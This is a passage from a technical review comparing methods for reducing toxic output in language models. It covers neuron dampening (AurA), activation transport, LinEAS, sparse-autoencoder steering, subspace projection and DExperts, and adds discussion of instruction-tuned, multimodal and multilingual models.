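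| | | Mean-AcT | 0.54% | Perplexity +0.23, MMLU −1.5 |
| | | Linear-AcT | 0.56% | Perplexity +0.81, MMLU −1.8 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | Share of continuations, RoBERTa classifier | None | 5.80% | Perplexity 9.06, MMLU 65.3 |
| | | AurA | 1.90% | Perplexity +0.45, MMLU +0.2 |
| | | ITI-C | 1.60% | Perplexity +0.42, MMLU −0.6 |
| | | Mean-AcT | 1.38% | Perplexity +0.49, MMLU −0.7 |
| | | Linear-AcT | 1.35% | Perplexity +0.49, MMLU −0.8 |
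| GPT-2 XL | Share of prompts with a toxic continuation in 25, RoBERTa classifier | None | 0.382 | |
| | | DExperts | 0.321 | Two further models |
| | | AurA | 0.289 | Perplexity −0.96 |
| Qwen3-4B | Toxicity rate on RealToxicityPrompts | None | 19.17% | |
| | | AurA | 10.83% | −1.48 points on average over three ability tests |

Toxicity figures in this table aren't comparable across models because they use different measures. Gemma's 4.17% is the share of continuations that are toxic, while GPT-2 XL's 0.382 is the probability that a prompt produces at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. If every prompt carried the same 4.17% risk per continuation, Gemma would produce at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for about 65% of prompts.

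On Gemma 2, AcT is clearly more effective than AurA, leaving about 6 toxic continuations per 1,000 compared with AurA's 21. On Llama 3, AcT leaves 14 and AurA leaves 19, but the five runs vary enough that this difference could be chance. AurA preserves MMLU scores best on both models. It also raises the perplexity of the generated text the least, apart from a much weaker steering method called ActAdd. On Gemma 2, perplexity rises by 0.36 with AurA and by 1.31 with Linear-AcT.

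The researchers also used Llama 3 (8B)-Instruct to judge the continuations, as a check that doesn't rely on the RoBERTa classifier. All the methods appeared less effective by this measure. AurA reduced the share of toxic continuations by a factor of 1.5 on Gemma and 1.8 on Llama 3, while Linear-AcT reduced it by factors of 3.2 and 2.2.

The comparison is a little uneven. Where a method has a strength setting, Rodríguez and colleagues reported the strength that lowered toxicity most while raising Wikipedia perplexity by less than 1 point. AurA has only one strength, so they compared it untuned with tuned versions of the other methods. In AcT's favour, its best strength was always its default of 1, whereas ITI-C's was 8 on Gemma and 3 on Llama 3. A fairer test would weaken AcT until it did as little damage as AurA, then compare toxicity.

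The results also only weakly support the argument about distributions. Mean-AcT shifts the average and ignores the spread, yet it reduces toxicity as much as Linear-AcT and raises Gemma's Wikipedia perplexity less. Matching the spread seems to matter more when the aim is to add a concept to the text. The concept's presence peaked at a strength of about 1 with Linear-AcT, but the mean shift needed about 2.5.

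AurA is poorly suited to strengthening a desired behaviour. When Rodríguez and colleagues tried to make models more truthful, Linear-AcT raised accuracy on the stricter version of TruthfulQA from 21.05% to 26.00% on Gemma and from 25.46% to 33.22% on Llama 3. AurA changed it by less than 0.2 percentage points on either model. Dampening can weaken a signal for falsehood, but it has no added term that pushes activations towards the values associated with true answers. This result also makes it less likely that the TruthfulQA gains in the original AurA experiments reflect a general benefit of dampening, although those experiments dampened toxicity experts and used older models.

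A limited literature search found no re-test of AurA on a model larger than Llama 3 (8B). The largest model it has been tested on therefore seems to be Falcon-40B, in the original experiments. AurA's performance on the largest current open models is unknown.

### Training all the layers together

AcT fits its maps one layer at a time, so the map for an early layer doesn't account for what later layers do with its output. *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with LinEAS ("linear end-to-end activation steering"), which uses the same kind of map, with one $w$ and one $b$ per activation, but trains all the maps together.

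In each training step, toxic sentences pass through the model with the current maps in place. For each activation, the method sorts the values these sentences produce, compares them with the sorted values that non-toxic sentences produce in the unmodified model, and adds up the squared differences over all layers. Gradient descent then adjusts every $w$ and $b$ to reduce this total, while the model's own weights stay fixed. An early map can therefore change to correct a mismatch that appears only several layers later.

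This method needed only 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic Jigsaw comments, compared with AurA's 2,500, but training took 564 seconds, compared with 16 for Linear-AcT. The researchers added a demanding baseline that fine-tunes the model by reinforcement learning (RL), with the RoBERTa classifier as the reward. This gives RL an unusual advantage, since the same classifier scores the final test. The table shows the percentage of toxic continuations on RTP and on Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity (TET), a set of 2,546 harder prompts.

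| Model | RTP: none | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | RL | TET: none | Linear-AcT | LinEAS | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen (1.5B) | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.07 | 1.07 | 23.09 | 13.88 | 12.70 | 7.94 |
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 4.00 | 1.60 | 0.73 | 0.83 | 13.39 | 7.76 | 4.02 | 3.47 |
| DeepSeek (7B) | 4.30 | 2.23 | 2.30 | 1.97 | 18.62 | 11.08 | 12.09 | 5.07 |
| Qwen (7B) | 3.92 | 2.25 | 1.88 | 1.30 | 25.16 | 16.04 | 15.39 | 6.59 |

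LinEAS beats Linear-AcT on three of the four models, though only the improvement on Gemma is large. LinEAS raised Wikipedia perplexity by less than 0.7 and lowered MMLU by less than 1 point. Rodríguez and colleagues describe it as often on par with RL. That is fair for RTP, but on TET LinEAS is well behind RL on every model except Gemma. In the LinEAS experiments, Linear-AcT reduced toxicity on Gemma by a factor of 2.5, compared with 7.5 in its own paper. The LinEAS experiments fitted Linear-AcT on fewer sentences and applied it to a different type of layer, so a method's results can depend heavily on the set-up.

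The LinEAS result most relevant to AurA is that changing a small share of activations can be enough. LinEAS can include a penalty for every $w$ that differs from 1 and every $b$ that differs from 0. With this penalty, the maps changed only about 1% of activations in Qwen (7B) and reduced toxicity just as much as without it, while perplexity and MMLU improved. AurA changes about a quarter of the neurons it searches. LinEAS acts on different layers, so the result doesn't directly apply to AurA, but it suggests that dampening the many weak experts may be unnecessary.

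AurA doesn't appear in these tests, or in the main comparison by Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues. They held every method to the same limits, choosing the strength that lowered toxicity most on TET without raising perplexity by more than 5% or lowering MMLU by more than 3%. This changed the ranking. In the LinEAS paper, a mean-shift method called CAA had reduced Gemma's MMLU score to 26.86, close to guessing, when applied to all layers at full strength. When applied to the attention layers under the common limits, CAA lowered Gemma's toxicity from 18.53% to 4.51%, compared with 6.50% for LinEAS, and kept an MMLU score of 51.79. A good method can therefore look useless if its strength isn't tuned, which is a reason to give AurA a strength setting before comparing it again.

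Adding classifiers that switch steering off on harmless tokens lowered the toxicity of LinEAS further, from 6.50% to 2.26%. The numbers from these two papers can't be combined, because the unmodified Gemma 2 scores 13.39% on TET in one and 18.53% in the other, even though the papers share two authors and use the same prompts and toxicity classifier.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

AurA's unit is the neuron, which may respond to several things besides toxicity. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that tries to find cleaner units. It takes the model's internal state $x$ between two blocks and rewrites it as a combination of many more "features", only a few of which are active at once:

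$$h = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}h + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each feature has its own direction $v_f$, a column of the decoder matrix $W_{\text{dec}}$. If a feature represents only insults, removing it should not affect the model's other abilities.

Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Bad Tokens*, tested this on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 (2B) with existing SAEs of roughly 16,000 to 65,000 features. They fed the models a list of profane and derogatory terms and noted which features were active most strongly or on the most terms. Then they read automatically written descriptions of those features and discarded the irrelevant features, which left three to eight per layer. Unlike AurA's ranking, this method doesn't measure how often a feature is active on harmless text, so it relies on the descriptions being accurate.

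Setting the chosen features to zero lowered the average Detoxify score on 1,199 especially difficult RTP prompts by about 0.14 for GPT-2 Small and by 0.05 to 0.08 for Gemma. Training on preference data with DPO did better on both models.

The other intervention subtracts a feature's direction from the internal state at every token:

$$x' = x - \alpha_f\,v_f$$

This is a mean-shift method in the sense used above, with $w$ = 1 and a constant $b$. It lowered toxicity much more, nearly to zero on GPT-2 Small at the highest strengths. But at strengths of 1.5 and above, nearly all of GPT-2 Small's text was rated incoherent by a large language model that judged the fluency of 250 samples. The scaling may explain this incoherence. Goyal and colleagues set $\alpha_f$ to the chosen strength times the feature's highest activation in the SAE's training data, so at a strength of 2, the method subtracts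 twice that maximum from every token, even those where the feature is inactive.

Steering disrupted Gemma far less. The model's average toxicity fell to 0.11 with little change in fluency. Yang and colleagues measured 0.488 for the unmodified model on prompts from the same difficult set. The 0.11 result is very good, but it may be slightly optimistic because Goyal and colleagues tried the features one at a time and reported the one that lowered toxicity most.

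They also tried subtracting the direction only from texts, or only from tokens, where the feature was clearly active. On GPT-2 Small, this kept more of the text at least partly fluent but reduced toxicity less. Scores on standard ability tests stayed stable throughout, even when the generated text was incoherent, which is another reason not to rely on multiple-choice tests to measure damage.

As the number of features in an SAE grows, one broad feature can split into several narrow ones, and suppressing one leaves the others active. Goyal and colleagues found that this made detoxification less effective. AurA faces a similar problem with redundant neurons but deals with it by dampening all of them. It also works on any model whose weights are available, whereas SAE steering requires an SAE trained for that model. Goyal and colleagues compared their method with five others, but not with AurA,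 so it isn't clear whether SAEs' cleaner units lead to a better trade-off.

### Subspaces

A toxic signal can also be spread over several directions that don't line up with any neuron. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?*, look for these directions in the model's final internal state, just before the output layer. They have the model continue 2,000 toxic prompts and score the continuations with the RoBERTa classifier. They then remove or mask one token at a time and label it toxic if the toxicity score drops by more than a set amount. For each toxic token $y$, they compute the gradient of its log-probability with respect to the final state $h$, which is the direction of change in $h$ that raises the token's probability fastest. Finally, they use singular value decomposition to find the main directions among these gradients, which form the toxic subspace.

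If $r_v$ is the output layer's row of weights for token $v$, the gradient has a simple form:

$$\nabla_h \log p(y \mid h) = r_y - \sum_v p(v \mid h)\,r_v$$

It is the toxic token's row minus the average of all rows, with each row weighted by its token's current probability. The subspace therefore consists largely of the directions the output layer uses to produce swear words and similar tokens. The subspace is more closely tied to what the model writes than AurA's ranking is, but using it may do little against abuse expressed in ordinary words.

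During generation, the method shrinks the part of the state that lies in the subspace:

$$h' = h - \beta P h$$

Here $P$ picks out the part of $h$ inside the subspace. Setting $\beta$ = 0.5, as for Mistral-7B, halves that part and leaves the rest of $h$ unchanged. The method is in effect DAMP with rotated axes, because it multiplies a few directions, rather than a few neurons, by one constant. It also shares DAMP's drawback with negative values. If the state already points away from a swear word along one of these directions, halving that component makes the word slightly more likely.

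On difficult RTP prompts, the average Detoxify score of Mistral-7B fell from 50.39% to 31.39%, but perplexity rose 19%, from 7.71 to 9.19. On a fine-tuned version of Mistral, perplexity rose 36%. These increases contradict Singh and colleagues' conclusion that their method reduces toxicity without increasing perplexity. Average accuracy on seven multiple-choice tasks hardly changed. A variant that acts only when a classifier predicts toxicity had a lower toxicity score (28.60%) and a smaller increase in perplexity (to 8.58).

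Neuron dampening had almost no effect on GPT-2 Medium, where toxicity fell from 54.25% to 53.93%. The choice to dampen neurons in the last layer is a more likely cause than the model's small size, which is the explanation Singh and colleagues give. DETOX, an earlier method that removes toxic subspaces from the weights of many layers, lowered the same model's toxicity to 24.49%.

Singh and colleagues criticise AurA for relying on correlations between activations and toxicity labels, but they compared their own method with DETOX and EigenShift, not AurA. Their method, like EigenShift, intervenes at the output layer. On Mistral-7B it resulted in lower toxicity than either DETOX or EigenShift, and adding it to DETOX reduced toxicity from 34.78% to 29.68%. Their method and DETOX remove partly different signals, so combining AurA with an intervention at the output layer might also help, but this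 is untested.

### Whole layers and attention heads

Meow2X, a method from Beniwal and Singh's *Where Does Toxicity Live?*, is coarser because it turns down an entire part of a layer. It selects the layers whose average activations differ most between toxic and neutral prompts, then scales down all the outputs of their attention or MLP part. With a strength $s$, "deactivation" multiplies the outputs by $1-s$ and "dampening" multiplies them by $1-s/2$, so dampening is deactivation at half strength. An "adaptive" version scales a layer down more when a few neurons account for most of its difference in activation.

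Meow2X is less selective than AurA, since a neuron unrelated to toxicity gets the same factor as the best toxicity detector in its layer. Beniwal and Singh report that deactivation and dampening each reduced toxicity by an average of 25%, and that full deactivation caused severe damage in one case. They object that AurA has to identify its expert neurons again for each model, but Meow2X also has to reselect its layers.

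Their second method, TRNE, edits the weights permanently. With $\mu_T$ and $\mu_N$ as a layer's average inputs on toxic and neutral text, and $\delta = \mu_T - \mu_N$, the edit is

$$W_{\text{new}} = W - \alpha\,\frac{\delta\,\mu_T^{\top}}{\lVert\mu_T\rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For an input that resembles $\mu_T$, the edited layer subtracts about $\alpha\delta$ from its output. An input at right angles to $\mu_T$ passes through unchanged, and Beniwal and Singh expect this of neutral text. It seems unlikely, because average activations on toxic and neutral text usually have a lot in common. If $\mu_N$ is close to $\mu_T$, neutral text undergoes nearly the same subtraction. (As written, the formula also works only for layers with equally large inputs and outputs, which excludes the contracting layer of an MLP, so the actual code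 must differ.)

They scored the edited models with two safety classifiers, LlamaGuard and PolyGuard. The table shows selected results for edits to MLP layers.

| Model | Layers edited | Strength | Unsafe: LlamaGuard | Unsafe: PolyGuard | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2B) | 5 | 2 | 0.4% → 0.0% | 28.2% → 24.8% | 29.91 → 30.65 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 5 | 5 | 2.2% → 1.0% | 37.8% → 32.2% | 22.17 → 24.83 |
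| TinyLlama (1.1B) | 10 | 2 | 4.4% → 3.0% | 44.6% → 29.8% | 17.59 → 19.45 |
| Qwen 2.5 (1.5B) | 10 | 5 | 2.6% → 2.6% | 44.8% → 38.2% | 18.19 → 35.80 |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10 | 20 | 2.2% → 0.0% | 39.8% → 0.0% | 22.17 → 9,297 |

The model in the last row has a perfect safety score but no longer produces coherent text. The same strength also made Gemma's text incoherent, but its unsafe rate, as measured by PolyGuard, rose by 21 percentage points.

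The two classifiers' scores differ widely even for the unmodified models. When Beniwal and Singh edited attention layers instead, the LlamaGuard scores improved and the PolyGuard scores worsened. They think this is because PolyGuard also penalises refusals and evasive answers. Both classifiers cover many kinds of unsafe content besides toxicity, including privacy violations and self-harm, so neither set of scores is comparable with AurA's.

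These methods also depend on toxicity being localized within the model, and the evidence on this is inconsistent. Beniwal and Singh found the largest differences in the early MLP layers of Qwen 2.5, but TRNE's selection pointed to late layers in Llama 3.2. On Mistral-7B, Singh and colleagues found that intervening at the last layer had the largest effect. AurA avoids choosing a layer by scoring neurons in every MLP layer.

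Neuron dampening leaves out attention, which may be a missed opportunity. *Head Pursuit* (2025) intervenes on attention heads, the units within an attention layer that each move their own kind of information between tokens. Acting on 32 selected heads reduced the number of toxic continuations by 34% on RTP and 51% on TET, while acting on 32 random heads had little effect on TET and slightly increased toxicity on RTP. Toxic keywords that had not been used to choose the heads also appeared 28% less often on RTP. Attention therefore seems to contribute to toxic output, but nobody seems to have tested whether dampening heads and MLP neurons together works better than dampening either alone.

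### DExperts and other changes to token probabilities

DExperts leaves the model's activations alone and changes the probabilities of the next token. It uses two smaller models, an "expert" that someone has fine-tuned on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" fine-tuned on toxic ones. At each step it combines their predictions with those of the base model:

$$p(x_t) \propto p_{\text{base}}(x_t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{expert}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{anti}}(x_t)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

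Suppose the expert gives an insult a probability of 0.5% and the anti-expert gives it 4%. The ratio is 1/8, so with $\alpha$ = 1.5 the insult becomes about 23 times less likely relative to a word that has the same probability under both models. Words of that kind keep their original proportions to one another, regardless of the base model's neuron activations.

AurA's lead over DExperts is modest (an RTP score of 0.289 compared with 0.321), and the two were compared only on GPT-2 XL, the model on which AurA had its weakest result. DExperts is also harder to apply to other models, because its formula compares probabilities token by token, which requires all three models to share a vocabulary. A new model family would usually need a newly trained expert and anti-expert.

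The 2026 replication of DExperts on GPT-2 Small by Surana and colleagues gives a better idea of the method's practical drawbacks. Without DExperts, about 4.2% of continuations of non-toxic prompts scored at least 0.5 for toxicity on Perspective, and with it none did in their RTP test. But the text became repetitive, so they had to lower $\alpha$ from 2.0 to 1.5 and add a penalty for repeated words. The penalty may have affected the toxicity scores, and their description of the baseline doesn't include one.

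Generating a continuation took 2.0 seconds instead of 0.2. The slowdown would probably be less than tenfold for larger models. All three models in the replication were the same size, so running them should take about three times the computation, and the rest of the slowdown presumably comes from the implementation. Adding two models of that size to GPT-2 XL would increase the number of parameters by only about 16%. AurA adds no parameters or computation, since its factors are already in the weights.

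Newer decoding methods need fewer extra components. Reward-augmented decoding (RAD) uses one additional model to score possible next tokens and favours the less toxic ones. In *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026), a mild setting of RAD lowered the toxic rate of Llama 3.1 (8B) from 10.1% to 6.5% with almost no change in perplexity. A stronger setting lowered it to 3.0% but raised perplexity from 3.11 to 3.35. The prompts came from AttaQ, a set of adversarial questions, and Perspective scored the answers, so these figures can't be compared with AurA's results on Llama 3.

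## Does dampening work on instruction-tuned, non-English and multimodal models?

AurA lowers toxicity in at least one instruction-tuned model, and its formula also works in several models that take both images and text. The evidence for languages other than English is indirect, because the relevant studies select or adjust neurons differently. Results in all these settings depend heavily on the examples researchers use to find the neurons.

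### Polite and hostile instructions

Suau and colleagues tested AurA on Falcon-7B-instruct, the instruction-tuned version of Falcon-7B. AurA lowered the model's RTP score from 0.385 to 0.175, a factor of 2.2, which is close to its effect on the base model. Perplexity on Wikipedia rose 7%, from 12.2 to 13.1.

Users can also ask an instruction-tuned model to be polite or rude. The researchers therefore placed an instruction before every RTP prompt. Eleven of the instructions asked for polite or harmless text, and the other 12 mostly asked for the opposite.

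| Instruction before the prompt | RTP score without AurA | RTP score with AurA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385 | 0.175 |
| Polite, average of 11 | 0.309 | 0.166 |
| Hostile, average of 10 | 0.622 | 0.288 |
| Hostile, asking for harmful, unethical and foolish text | 0.860 | 0.612 |
| Hostile, asking for the voice of an unethical and foolish person | 0.767 | 0.697 |

AurA alone reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.20. Polite instructions alone reduced it by a factor of 1.28 on average, and the two together by 2.35. The instructions therefore added little to AurA, although Suau and colleagues present the result as AurA strengthening the instructions. If the two effects were independent, the combined factor would be about 2.8. With three of the 11 polite instructions, the dampened model scored slightly worse than it did with none. The best combination scored 0.131 and used an instruction to write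 like a peaceful and wise person.

AurA is more useful when instructions conflict. One polite instruction lowered the original model's score to 0.233, but adding a hostile instruction after it raised the score to 0.372. With AurA, the score with both instructions was 0.230. The dampening is in the weights, so a user who can only write prompts can't remove it.

Under hostile instructions, AurA reduced toxicity by a factor of 2 on average. For 10 of the 12 instructions, it brought the score below 0.385, the original model's score with no instruction. The two exceptions, in the last rows of the table, fell from 0.860 to 0.612 and from 0.767 to 0.697. The first drop understates the improvement because the RTP score rises more slowly when toxic continuations are common. If all prompts were equally likely to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations would have fallen by about half, from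 7.6% to 3.7%. The second drop is small by either measure.

Suau and colleagues attribute these failures to the data, because both instructions ask mainly for unethical and foolish text, which the Jigsaw comments may not cover. This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The RoBERTa classifier also learned from Jigsaw's labels, and it flagged the resulting text as toxic, so the model was still writing the kind of text that the comments do cover. Perhaps the instructions activate neurons that represent a certain kind of character, and these neurons, which AurA leaves mostly intact, make insults more likely.

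AurA reduced toxicity by a factor of 2.5 under another hostile instruction that also asked for less ethical language. Only the two instructions where it failed mention foolishness, so the lack of foolish examples in the toxic comments may matter more than the lack of unethical ones. Adding both kinds of example and recomputing the dampening factors would test this.

Falcon-7B-instruct dates from 2023, and in these tests it completes sentences rather than holding a conversation. *Where Does Toxicity Live?* covers newer models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, most of them instruction-tuned. However, its method scales whole layers, and it leaves a quantitative comparison with AurA to future work.

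### Toxic wording and harmful content

The Jigsaw comments and the RTP classifier deal with abusive language, so a better RTP score is weak evidence of how a model answers a dangerous request. A calm explanation of how to make a poison, for example, can be dangerous without containing any abusive language.

AurA's formula isn't specific to toxicity. Suau and colleagues expect it to work for any concept that a set of sentences can represent, provided that the sentences include relevant examples and the model has neurons that detect the concept. They did not test other concepts, and they warn that the technique could lead to censorship tools. Changing the examples may not be enough to adapt AurA to another use. When Wu and colleagues later used it to stop Llama 3 from complying with harmful requests, the model lost most of its measured abilities.

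### SGM: dampening after image and text meet

SGM, a method from Wang and colleagues, applies AurA's formula to models that answer questions about images. In LLaVA-1.5, a vision encoder converts an image into vectors, and a small network called a projector translates them into the format the language model uses for tokens. The language model then processes the image and the text as one sequence.

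SGM acts only after this point. It scales the outputs of all three linear layers in each of the language model's MLP blocks and leaves the vision encoder and the projector unchanged. AurA scales the same kinds of layers in Llama 2, and in the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA they also have the same dimensions.

Each neuron's factor is again 2(1 − AUROC). The factors differ from those of text-only AurA because the AUROCs come from different examples. For these, Wang and colleagues built a dataset called MM-TOXIC-QA:

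1. They took images from two safety datasets, MM-SafetyBench and BeaverTails-V, and used GPT-4 to select mainly those with moderately or severely harmful content.
2. They discarded the original questions and answers. For each image, they picked one of three image-and-text models at random and told it to describe the image in profane and aggressive language.
3. They checked that the responses were toxic, using both automatic and human review.
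4. GPT-4 rewrote each toxic response into a safe one, keeping the meaning and format as close as possible.

The result is 2,163 pairs, 1,180 with images from MM-SafetyBench and 983 with images from BeaverTails-V.

The pairing may help protect the model's ability to interpret images. If the image comes first in the input, the response that follows can't affect the activations at the image tokens. A neuron whose highest activation always falls on an image token will have the same maximum for both responses in a pair, so its AUROC will be 0.5 and SGM won't dampen it. Text-only examples don't protect neurons in this way.

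Pairing could also explain why SGM dampens a larger share of neurons than AurA usually does. If the two responses in a pair have similar lengths, about half of the neurons unrelated to toxicity should score above 0.5 by chance. In the AurA experiments, differences in comment length may have lowered that share. Wang and colleagues instead suggest that combining images with text makes the model's features more prone to toxicity.

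Wang and colleagues tested SGM on 313 examples from a part of MM-SafetyBench that they had kept out of MM-TOXIC-QA. They used images with and without hostile slogans, and GPT-4 and human reviewers judged the answers. InferAligner, one of the methods in the comparison, adds safety vectors to the model's internal states. ECSO prompts the model to judge its own answer and, if the answer seems unsafe, has it answer again from a written description of the image.

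| Method on LLaVA-1.5-7B | Harmful answers, images without slogans | Harmful answers, images with slogans |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 44% |
| InferAligner | 36% | 33% |
| ECSO | 12% | 15% |
| SGM | 3% | 6% |
| SGM with ECSO | 4% | 4% |

SGM did this while refusing only 0.2% of requests, compared with 40.7% for ECSO. Three human annotators, judging independently, also found that the share of harmful answers fell from 48% to 5%. On ShareGPT4V-7B, a similar model, their figure fell from 22% to 5%.

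These results are impressive, but the test closely resembled the data used to find the neurons. The images were new, but the prompts again asked for profane or aggressive descriptions, and Wang and colleagues give the same sample prompts for testing and for creating the toxic responses. MM-SafetyBench has categories such as fraud and health consultation, but a less abusive description of an image from the health category doesn't show that the model would give safer medical advice. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation focuses on explicit toxicity.

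Dampening had a small effect on fluency. Three annotators rated the fluency of 50 outputs per model from 1 to 10. The average fell from 7.2 to 6.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B and changed by at most 0.2 for the other three models.

Dampening did more damage to scores on MM-VET, a set of open-ended questions about images. LLaVA-1.5-7B's total score fell from 25.1 to 23.4. Scores for reading text within images fell most, by 16% to 20% in three of the four models. The fourth, ShareGPT4V, improved slightly on both measures.

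Using image-and-text examples clearly worked better than using text alone. LLaVA-1.5-7B kept 78.7% of its MM-VET score with AurA's text-only factors, which had cut many of its answers short, and 92.9% with SGM. The text-only factors also made the model about 160 times as likely to stop at the first token, although that was still rare, at 0.07%.

### Neurons found with English text

English data is enough to find the neurons to dampen in other languages only if neurons that respond to English abuse also respond to abuse in those languages and make the model more likely to produce it. Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, found such neurons in mGPT, a multilingual model with 1.3 billion parameters.

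Researchers trained a linear classifier on English Jigsaw comments and selected the 100 neurons whose output vectors pointed most closely in its toxic direction. They kept the 36 that were active, on average, while the model continued toxic English prompts. Many of these neurons raise the probability of related words in several languages. One does this for words for propaganda in both English and Russian.

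Li and colleagues then subtracted a constant from the activations of those 36 neurons, out of 196,608. Average toxicity across 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. Adding a constant to four neurons related to sex made the model continue harmless openings in English, Chinese, French and Spanish with obscene text. Neurons found with English data can therefore influence toxicity in other languages, at least in this model.

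AurA might achieve less with the same neurons because it can't reverse a neuron's effect. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and an output vector that points towards toxicity, multiplying the activation by 0.2 leaves a smaller push in that direction. Subtracting 5 changes the activation to −3, so the neuron pushes away from toxicity. This reversal may also explain why 36 neurons had such a large effect here, while Yang and colleagues reproduced at most 24% of DPO's effect with 256 neurons, which they changed only as far as their post-DPO values.

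Li and colleagues also trained mGPT with DPO, using only English preference data. The share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 fell from 46.8% to 3.9% across the 17 languages. The toxicity of the worst continuations fell most in languages that the model represents similarly to English. The researchers measured this similarity by how often they could match a sentence to its English translation using only the model's internal states, and found a correlation of 0.73 with the drop in toxicity. Romance and Germanic languages benefited most, while Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the least training text, benefited least.

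English-based dampening would probably follow the same pattern, since it also relies on shared representations. But Li and colleagues needed languages that Perspective supports, so all 17 have a fair amount of text available, and the result may not hold for languages with much less. They also note that in earlier work, training a model to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly between languages, which is another reason to treat toxic wording and harmful content separately.

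### A shared set of neurons across seven languages

A newer test by Basu, Das and colleagues (2026), in *SEDATE*, scales neurons down as AurA does, but selects them using translated examples. The researchers translated harmful and harmless English texts into French, German, Spanish, Italian, Chinese and Japanese. They then translated the results back into English and discarded texts that no longer closely matched the original, which left 3,745 harmful texts and 4,577 harmless ones. For each language, they measured how often each neuron was active on the two kinds of text. If $p$ is the harmful texts' share of the sum of the two rates, the neuron's score is the entropy

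$$H = -\big(p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)\big)$$

A low score with $p$ above 0.5 means the neuron is active almost only on harmful texts. The researchers kept the neurons that ranked highly in all seven languages.

Ranking neurons by entropy can favour very different ones from ranking them by AUROC. A neuron that is active only once, on a harmful text, has the best possible entropy, 0, but an AUROC barely above 0.5. Requiring agreement between languages helps only partly, because the texts are translations of one another, so the same unusual example can appear in all seven languages.

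During generation, SEDATE monitors the average activation of the shared neurons. Only if that average passes a threshold does it scale the neurons down and add a vector that steers the model towards harmless text. The researchers set the threshold so that only about 1% of harmless texts would exceed it. If the average stays high for too many steps in a row, SEDATE replaces the answer with a fixed refusal.

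Basu and colleagues tested base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen 2.5, plus the instruction-tuned model Aya. A separate model scored how harmful each answer was. The harm score fell for every model in all seven languages, by an average of 0.20 points for the base models and 0.16 for the instruction-tuned ones. For the base Llama model, it fell by 0.43 in English and by 0.13 to 0.20 in the other six languages.

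They also tested languages that weren't used to select the neurons, and describe the loss of effectiveness as modest. That description fits Portuguese, where the base Llama model's score fell by 0.21, slightly more than in Spanish, but not Arabic, where it fell by only 0.05.

These scores combine the effects of dampening, steering and refusal, so they don't show how much dampening would achieve alone. Basu and colleagues write that suppression without steering tends to produce evasive or broken text. They defined their "aggression" neurons using texts from a dataset of harmful questions, so the results are more relevant to harmful content than to insults.

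SEDATE provides some evidence on how dampening affects legitimate tasks that involve violent material. Scores on mathematics and reading comprehension hardly changed, but the quality score for news summaries fell by up to 7.6 points. The researchers attribute the drop to news about crime and violence, which can activate the dampened neurons even when the task is harmless.

Neither Li and colleagues nor Basu and colleagues tested AurA itself. Shaik and colleagues used Chinese posts to find single neurons that can detect toxicity in Chinese, but this does not show that dampening those neurons reduces it. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that methods which work in English often do worse in languages with little data or complex word forms, and calls for tests that go beyond translated English prompts. Relying on translation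 could also affect which neurons are chosen, since translated comments can omit insults that exist only in the target language.

### Mixture-of-experts and reasoning models

Suau and colleagues tested only dense models, in which every token passes through the same MLP in each block. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. AurA needs each neuron's maximum activation on every comment, but a neuron has no activation if the router sends all of the comment's tokens to other MLPs. Anyone applying AurA to such a model would have to decide whether to skip those comments for that neuron or count its activation as zero.

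Skipping them would make the scores noisier. If only a tenth of AurA's comments reached a neuron, the standard error of its AUROC would rise from 0.014 to about 0.046. Dampening early layers could also change which MLPs the router chooses in later layers, so the model might use neurons that had hardly affected its output before.

The original AurA experiments did not include reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before answering. The 20-token continuations in RTP are far too short to show whether small disturbances from dampening build up over thousands of tokens. A reasoning model may also need to quote or describe abuse in its intermediate steps to decide how to respond. Dampening could interfere with this even if the final answer is polite, so a useful test would score the reasoning and the answer separately.
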